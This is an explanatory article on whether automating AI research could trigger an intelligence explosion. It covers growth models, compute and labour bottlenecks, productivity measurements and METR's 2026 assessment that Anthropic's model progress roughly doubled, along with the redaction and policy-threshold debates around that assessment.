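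In the growth model, full automation means that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research done. On these figures, a doubling currently increases research by about half. The true increase is probably smaller, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and because it describes only the work that people do, which is one of several inputs to research.

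Other errors could be in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising, because a small improvement saves more work in a good agent than in a poor one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, a figure for pre-training, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all of AI development. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether the loop is already strong enough.

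In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, call these parameter estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper asks AI companies to fill in several of the missing figures by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments, data and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data exist on how much of their research spending goes on running AI agents.

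### Acceleration that runs out

The returns to research can change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which the loop passes the threshold for a while and then falls back. This could happen if AI is much better at improving some parts of model development than others. If two kinds of computation each make up half of the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one of them, making that half ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall figure to 1.98, and no further gain in that half can raise it past 2. Overall progress would soon stall, even if progress in the part that AI was improving looked explosive.

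*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps with the harvest but can reach only the low apples. In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents similarly found some improvements cheaply but gained little after spending a few thousand dollars. A company with a lot of unoptimised code could therefore get a burst of quick gains from a new model and mistake it for the start of an explosion. However, a better model might find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, so the plateau for one generation of agents doesn't show where the next will stop.

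A spurt in AI progress could also be limited to work that can be scored automatically, such as optimising algorithms, mathematics and programming, with much slower improvement at other jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a spurt in all kinds of work, though a narrow system might find a method that helps with all of them, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

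An explosion would also be possible with an r below 1 for software, because companies will not hold their computing fixed. They can spend the money that better AI earns on more chips, and the AI can help design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these feedback loops together and finds that they can overcome diminishing returns that would prevent an explosion from any one loop alone. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Here too, growth is infinite only in the model, and a loop that depends on factories and investment would be slower than one that depends on code.

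## Whether computing power and remaining human work hold progress back

Most estimates of the returns to research apply to a company in which AI does all the research. Until that happens, people do some of the work, and their pace limits the whole project. Even after full automation, experiments would take time and computing power. The argument's fourth premise is that neither limit stops the loop.

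### The slowest step

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes the work in 90 of them ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to nine, but the other ten days of human work remain, so the project takes 19 days, making it about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so AI could speed it up at most tenfold. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit on computer programs that run on many processors at once.

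The same arithmetic can make research speed up sharply when AI takes over the last tasks. Suppose research consists of ten tasks that each take people a tenth of the total time, and AI does each task 100 times as fast as people as soon as it can do that task.

| Tasks automated | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 100 |

Automating the first five tasks only doubles the project's speed, but automating the tenth makes it almost 11 times as fast as it was with nine. A company that automated one task a year would notice little change for the first five years and a great deal in the final year. This is the strongest reason to think that gradual automation could have a sudden effect. The last task can have this effect even if it is unimportant, as long as it is slow compared with everything else.

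The rate of research jumps here, so strictly speaking this would be an acceleration rather than a discontinuity in capability. But a company working 100 times as fast would finish in about five weeks the research that would have taken ten years at the original pace. Outsiders who saw only the finished models could hardly tell this from a discontinuity.

The size of the surge depends on how fast AI has become at the tasks it already does. If it did them only ten times as fast as people, automating the last task would slightly less than double the project's speed, from 5.3 to 10 times the human pace.

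### Working around people

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but organisations usually rearrange their work when one step holds up the rest. If an expert has to approve every experiment, the organisation can require approval only for the expensive ones. It can run two cheap experiments instead of choosing carefully between them. It can also move people who no longer write code to tasks that still need them.

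*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this kind of rearrangement in its model. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of work on 90% of research tasks. If extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another, total research can reach ten times what people would manage alone. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree the paper assumes, based on other economic models, the ceiling is about 370 times, and each halving of the tasks that only people can do raises it about sixfold. Getting close to such a ceiling would take an enormous amount of AI labour, but people could limit research far less than Amdahl's law suggests well before AI can do every task.

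In this model, an explosion doesn't require full automation, as long as the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. The paper uses METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At that rate, human tasks are probably not the main obstacle. In 80% of 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, the tighter limit was how quickly AI became cheaper to run. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the simulations, though the paper warns against reading this as a probability.

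The estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Real models have no such sharp cutoff, and they fail at some short tasks. For example, an experienced researcher may take ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, but this could remain human work even after agents can program for months.

AI could also take over the last tasks gradually, handling the easy cases first and leaving the hard ones to people. In the ten-task example, the speed would rise from 9.2 to about 17 if AI took over half of the final task, and to about 50 if it took over nine tenths. The speed would then climb steeply, and how sudden the surge felt would depend on how long AI took to get from the easy cases to the hard ones.

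Rapid progress might also begin while human researchers are still needed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. The two together might then make ten times as much progress as the researchers alone, because each would be good at what the other does badly.

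Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review the possible bottlenecks and find no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest of the work. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. METR looked for a bottleneck at Anthropic and found no clear one, but a task that people now do quickly enough could become one once everything around it is 100 times as fast.

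### Trading researchers for computing power

An AI company that had automated all its human tasks would still need chips to run experiments. How far a larger workforce could make up for a shortage of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, a large enough supply of one can make up for a fixed supply of the other.

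The usual way to put this into numbers is a constant-elasticity production function:

Research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The formula gives compute and labour equal weight. At an elasticity of exactly 1, it becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. Suppose compute, labour and output all start at 1, and AI then raises research labour 1,000-fold while the number of chips stays the same.

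| Elasticity | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

Output here means the amount of useful research done in a given time, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The same thousandfold increase in the workforce doubles the pace of research in the first row of the table and makes it 266 times as fast in the last, which is why people with similar views on everything else can disagree completely about an intelligence explosion.

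Estimates of the elasticity of substitution from the rest of the economy are mostly below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and a wider range that would cap the speed-up in AI progress at between twofold and 100-fold. But manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI companies.

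### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected staff numbers, salaries, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, one per company per year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. The more computing per employee companies bought in response, the higher the elasticity.

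When measured with raw computing power, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, so a shortage of chips would hardly hold back a large AI workforce. Whitfill and Wu then counted instead how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

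The same history can give both answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries and companies buy 100 times as much of it per researcher. That strong response to the price implies an elasticity of 2. Now suppose that the largest training run has also grown 100-fold. An experiment of that size costs ten times as much relative to a salary as the largest one did before. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which implies an elasticity of zero.

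The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. The data can't settle that, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption largely fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which would make research compute larger than training compute, not smaller, though the two figures may count different things.

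Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers would eventually set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Later work has not resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Since randomised experiments on research teams are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be guesses, but better informed than most people's.

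### Larger experiments or better ones

Time may be harder to replace than chips. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They also calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research are between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, less than half the length of one such training run. A company could shorten its training runs and repeatedly improve a finished model through post-training, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

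Small experiments are faster, but their results may not carry over to large models. Forethought generally thinks a software explosion is possible, but it takes this problem seriously. It writes that if algorithms improved only half as fast once training runs stopped growing, the returns to research would be half as high as the historical data suggest, which "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

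In its earlier note on compute, Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. Studies of other industries usually cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital of about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become more capable as well as more numerous. Forethought also cites eight AI researchers who were asked to imagine a company whose staff were all as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast.

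Forethought also finds the low ceilings hard to believe. At an elasticity of 0.7, even trillions of brilliant researchers could raise progress to only five or six times its current pace, however well they designed their experiments. This objection rests on a judgement about what such researchers would achieve, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic can accept the low ceiling.

A better argument comes from the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments researchers could run at close to full size fell sharply. If those experiments were the main limit, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which only near-full-size experiments count. It doesn't show that progress could continue on a fixed number of chips, because researchers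 were getting far more computing power for smaller experiments.

Forethought estimates that the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is between about 0.83 and 1. If so, the compute bottleneck matters little at first. With compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the output at the low end of that range and 3.2 times at the high end, while 100,000 times the labour gives 20 times and 316 times the output. A shortage of compute might therefore not prevent a period of fast progress from starting, but could end it. The note puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without extra hardware, at between 10% and 40%.

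### How much better choices save

The claim that good researchers can get by with less computing is testable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each could use one advanced chip for up to 40 hours. They described the experiments they wanted and the same coding agent ran them, so programming skill made little difference. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The standard for comparison was the best human attempt on each problem.

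Claude Opus 5.5 did best. On average, it needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same result, though the margin of error is wide (1.15 to 4.4 times). Each of its attempts also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' computing savings have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

These savings weaken the bottleneck because they make the scarce input more productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research output, but if each hour of computing becomes 2.3 times as productive, the ceiling rises to 4.6 times the original output. The savings also reduce waiting, since each participant ran one experiment after another on a single chip. A larger data centre allows more experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a result that researchers need before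 planning the next experiment.

However, the experiments took hours, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback, so the test can't show whether a model could predict which small-scale results will still hold in a three-month training run. The quality of the final results has also improved much more slowly than the savings, with no sign of acceleration, so models are mainly reaching good answers sooner. The savings must have a limit too, since even a perfect researcher has to run the decisive experiment once.

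### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, thinks many kinds of friction will keep AI progress from taking off. He first argued this in April 2025 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which replies to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research eventually becomes 1,000 times as productive. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as scientists understand more about intelligence.

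Lambert draws his examples from training models, where much of the work is looking through data and following hunches. While building Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and an agent guided by scores would not have looked for it. He also doubts that companies short of chips would let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of them.

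One reader, who considers a software explosion likely, replied in the comments that the scenario's largest speed-ups come only after AI surpasses people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The messiness therefore affects when that happens more than what follows. The reader thought that excellent AI programmers alone would speed up research about threefold. On chips, the reader argued that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of nine to 40 a year. If AI researchers made it fall faster, they would save more computing than they used, and a company would have good reason to give them more.

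By March 2026, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepted that models had become central to their own development, but he still expected progress to look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because each added agent brings more repetition and waste. He argued that a researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. The agents also tend to have the same ideas, since they are copies of similar models. In his experience, more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, where a change that raises one score often harms something else. People also decide who gets the chips, though he considered this a minor source of friction.

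Some of this has held up well. The agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment settled on similar ideas, although giving them varied starting points easily fixed this, and those in the shadow evaluations were better at engineering than at weighing criticism. His forecast of no obvious acceleration has held up less well, since both Epoch AI and METR have measured one. But they mostly measured work that a program can score, so their results don't refute his view that the rest of AI research will be slower.

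His doubts about companies handing over their chips are also weaker now that coding agents use a much larger share of OpenAI's research compute. That growth may have started from almost nothing, and people still set the compute budgets. But if the agents' work is worth the compute it uses, those people have a reason to keep raising the budgets.

### Chips, energy and data

A period of fast progress that lasted only months would have to rely on existing chips, because new factories and data centres take years to build. Growth in the supply of chips drives a large part of today's progress. If that growth stopped, software would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast to keep total progress at its present pace, based on Genewein and colleagues' figures for effective compute.

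Over a longer period, progress could draw on new hardware. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but they expect electricity, capital or the size of the economy to eventually limit this growth. Politics already limits it to some extent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years.

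Data could run short sooner. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can make their own training data where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, and AI research has many such tasks. In biology, the answers often have to come from a laboratory.

Forethought points out that if AI replaced the transformer with something better, the next models might be worse at AI research until they had learned to use the replacement. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it, but nobody would have written anything about the replacement. Training data from human experts would also stop helping once AI was better than the experts.

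Forethought expects these problems to slow an explosion without stopping it. If poor data makes three successive steps 50% longer, so that they take 18, 12 and 8 months instead of 12, 8 and 5.3, progress still accelerates. This conclusion depends on the delay staying proportional to the length of each step. If good data became harder to make with every generation, the third step might take as long as the first. Forethought is more worried about the period before full automation, because models have plenty of code to learn from but far less data that demonstrates good research taste.

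## How much AI already speeds up AI development

Several AI companies now leave most of their programming to AI, though none has fully automated its research, and outsiders have begun to measure the effect. Published figures range from a slowdown to a 12-fold gain, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure the share of the work that AI does. Others measure uplift, the factor by which AI raises one person's output. Only a few measure the acceleration of overall progress, meaning how much faster a company's models improve, which matters most for an intelligence explosion.

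The share of code that AI writes, the gain in engineers' productivity and the gain in the speed of AI progress can be very different, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose engineers at a company spend half their time writing code, and AI does 80% of that work for them. This saves 40% of their time, so each can do about 1.7 times as much as before. If the company's chips for experiments matter as much as its staff, and it gets no more of them, research output rises only by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3. Better algorithms might account for half of the improvement in the company's models and larger training runs for the other half. If training runs grow no faster than before, the models improve about 1.15 times as fast, or 15% faster, even though AI writes 80% of the code and engineers are 70% more productive.

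### The share of the work

AI's share of the work is the easiest of the three to count. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or added to its shared codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to Anthropic, the amount per engineer stayed flat for four years, began rising when AI agents arrived in 2025, and rose faster in 2026.

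The 80% share doesn't show how much output has grown. The company produces five times as much code if people still write as much as they used to, but the same amount as before if they write only a fifth as much. The eightfold rise is more informative, but Anthropic warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. People also ask for programs that they would never have bothered to write when code took more effort.

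Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public.

OpenAI measures time instead of code, and in September 2026 it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which would put agents' share of the total at about three quarters. But an agent-workday may be worth much less than a human one, and it may include some human work, since people often step in on longer tasks.

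### Uplift per person

Estimating how much AI speeds up researchers from the amount of code they produce requires an assumption about how useful the extra code is. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code means that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher gets done.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. It models a researcher's output as code multiplied by everything else, each raised to a power equal to its share of working time. If coding takes a third of the time, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the output. The multiple is 1.7 if coding takes a quarter of the time and 2.8 if it takes half. The formula already accounts for extra code being less useful than the first few programs, but not for AI writing 300 lines where a person would have written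 100, which would make the true uplift lower. In its July 2026 work on the expenditure horizon, METR also considers code output hard to convert into research productivity.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could, yet afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The models of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their own work at all.

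METR then tried to run a newer version of the trial, but developers had come to rely on AI so heavily that they wouldn't join a control group that had to work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Those who refuse are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so a trial that leaves them out will underestimate how useful it is. Timing the work has also become harder, because a developer may start an agent on one task and spend the next hour on something else, and it isn't obvious which task that hour belongs to. METR thinks the benefit from AI has grown but can no longer measure it reliably with this design.

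The remaining evidence comes mostly from surveys. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had changed the value of their work in early 2026, and the median answers ranged from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2. METR's *Featured Research* adds that there are reasons to doubt that the effect is this large.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In April 2026, they put their uplift with Mythos Preview at around four. By October, those using the company's most capable internal model put it at about 12 on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly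 because people had put little effort into their answers.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, even the lower figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood considered this very unlikely. By the same standard, a 12-fold speedup means doing in one day what used to take more than two working weeks.

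People can overestimate how much AI speeds up their work without meaning to. An engineer who asks an agent for ten charts may estimate that making them by hand would have taken all day. Without the agent, the engineer would have made only the two that mattered and moved on. Although the estimate is right about how long the ten charts would have taken, it is far too high as a measure of the work's value.

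In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence either way. It also thought the report had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

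### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on acceleration is how quickly the models improve, since faster research should lead to faster improvement. But outsiders see only the models a company releases. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, and on November 5 they published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

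METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

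METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year, which puts it roughly one year ahead of its earlier trend. This is a large acceleration but far short of a ten-year discontinuity.

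Including unreleased models raised the estimate noticeably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (a published report on the model's abilities and risks) gave a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

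METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR had the company's own compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Mythos Preview's lead probably came from its size, but one model can be much larger than the last without training compute growing any faster over several years.

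If so, software progress must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, hardware and spending together multiply effective compute by 3.75 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 3, for a combined factor of about 11.25. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies effective compute by about 127. If hardware and spending still contributed 3.75, algorithms would have to contribute about 34 instead of 3, or 3.2 times as many doublings a year as before. These estimates are for the industry, not for Anthropic, and the calculation assumes that each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to a model's score.

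Few people expected the result. METR explains that a large speed-up would be surprising because ideas get harder to find and much of progress depends on compute, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to compensate. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

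The 80% figure is a judgement, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration. One researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Brinsa (2026) reports both remarks in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* and adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but answers from employees who believe they are 12 times as productive would also be consistent with many other conclusions.

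The timing is somewhat better evidence. In the same months, Anthropic's engineers merged code at a sharply rising rate, while training compute grew no faster than before. AI's help could explain the change, but so could new methods that people would have found anyway, which explained an earlier change when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Separating the two would require knowing which discoveries depended on AI, and Anthropic removed some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations.

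Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

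So a company may have doubled its pace while people still did, or at least directed, the most important work. If so, the remaining human tasks have held progress back less than the strictest version of Amdahl's law would suggest, and any surge from automating the last of them would be still to come.

METR also found no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with the economic estimates, which disagree about these bottlenecks.

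### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in analysing the scores, which matter just as much. For example, a capability index has to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

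The estimate also falls, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide.

A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. METR warns that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and its models trailed OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index until Mythos Preview. A trailing company can improve quickly by adopting methods its competitors have already found. If this explains part of the acceleration, that part should fade now that Anthropic is at the front.

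AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress on less clearly specified work may have sped up less, and METR is more uncertain about it.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. METR notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which a full-year average would partly hide. AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than models' effects on real work. If Anthropic automates more of its research, the rate measured up to October may already be out of date.

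Readers can't weigh most of this evidence for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. METR could state its conclusions freely and say where they depended on missing material, but it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even with the full data, researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

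McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. Both reasons are plausible, and they would apply to nearly any good evidence on the subject. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena it.

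The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong. Every version of the analysis gives a figure above 1, and METR, which had not expected much acceleration, changed its mind after seeing the internal data. The case for a doubling is weaker, and the case that AI caused most of it depends largely on trusting METR.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a forum post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

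In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga (2026).

The private version was less certain. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of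 acceleration".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

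Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. METR's factor of two is the pace in October 2026 relative to an earlier period, whereas Anthropic's August statement compares the pace of its research with what it would be today without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one, so AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore accept all of METR's central estimates and still find a speedup below two using its own comparison.

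But AI's contribution could be larger than the simple calculation suggests. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using AI to write code. Progress before AI assistance may have been slower than that baseline, and the threshold is defined relative to the earlier pace. Without AI, progress might also have slowed as ideas became harder to find, instead of reaching 1.2 times the old rate.

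The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with much confidence whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold. Because the measurement is so uncertain, the early warning is most useful if the company acts on it before the answer is clear.

In his November 5 statement, McCandlish said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. An estimate of how fast its models improved before AI helped build them would answer part of the question. It is harder to establish how fast they would be improving now without AI, because Anthropic would have to take AI tools away from some of its researchers, and METR's experience suggests that few would agree to that.

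## Forecasts and how earlier ones have fared

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which led many people to expect full automation of AI research sooner, according to Mowshowitz. Forecasts still range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because people disagree and partly because they are forecasting different events.

### Who expects what

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, forecasts an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He bases this on public benchmarks, and though he considers each one flawed, he relies on the trend they share. He also argues that AI research is mostly patient engineering, so systems with few original ideas could still advance it. He doesn't expect such a system in 2026, but he thinks a model well behind the leading ones could train its successor from start to finish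 within a year or two.

Ryan Greenblatt forecasts nearly the same event. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he says he almost doubled his probability, from about 15%, after seeing agents complete software projects that would take people months or years. He warns that his guesses are unstable.

OpenAI's automated AI researcher is a target, so it has no probability attached. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Clark's event requires no human involvement, which is a much stricter condition, so OpenAI could meet its target before that event happens. OpenAI could also miss the target on purpose, since its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that companies will voluntarily slow down until they agree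 on safety standards.

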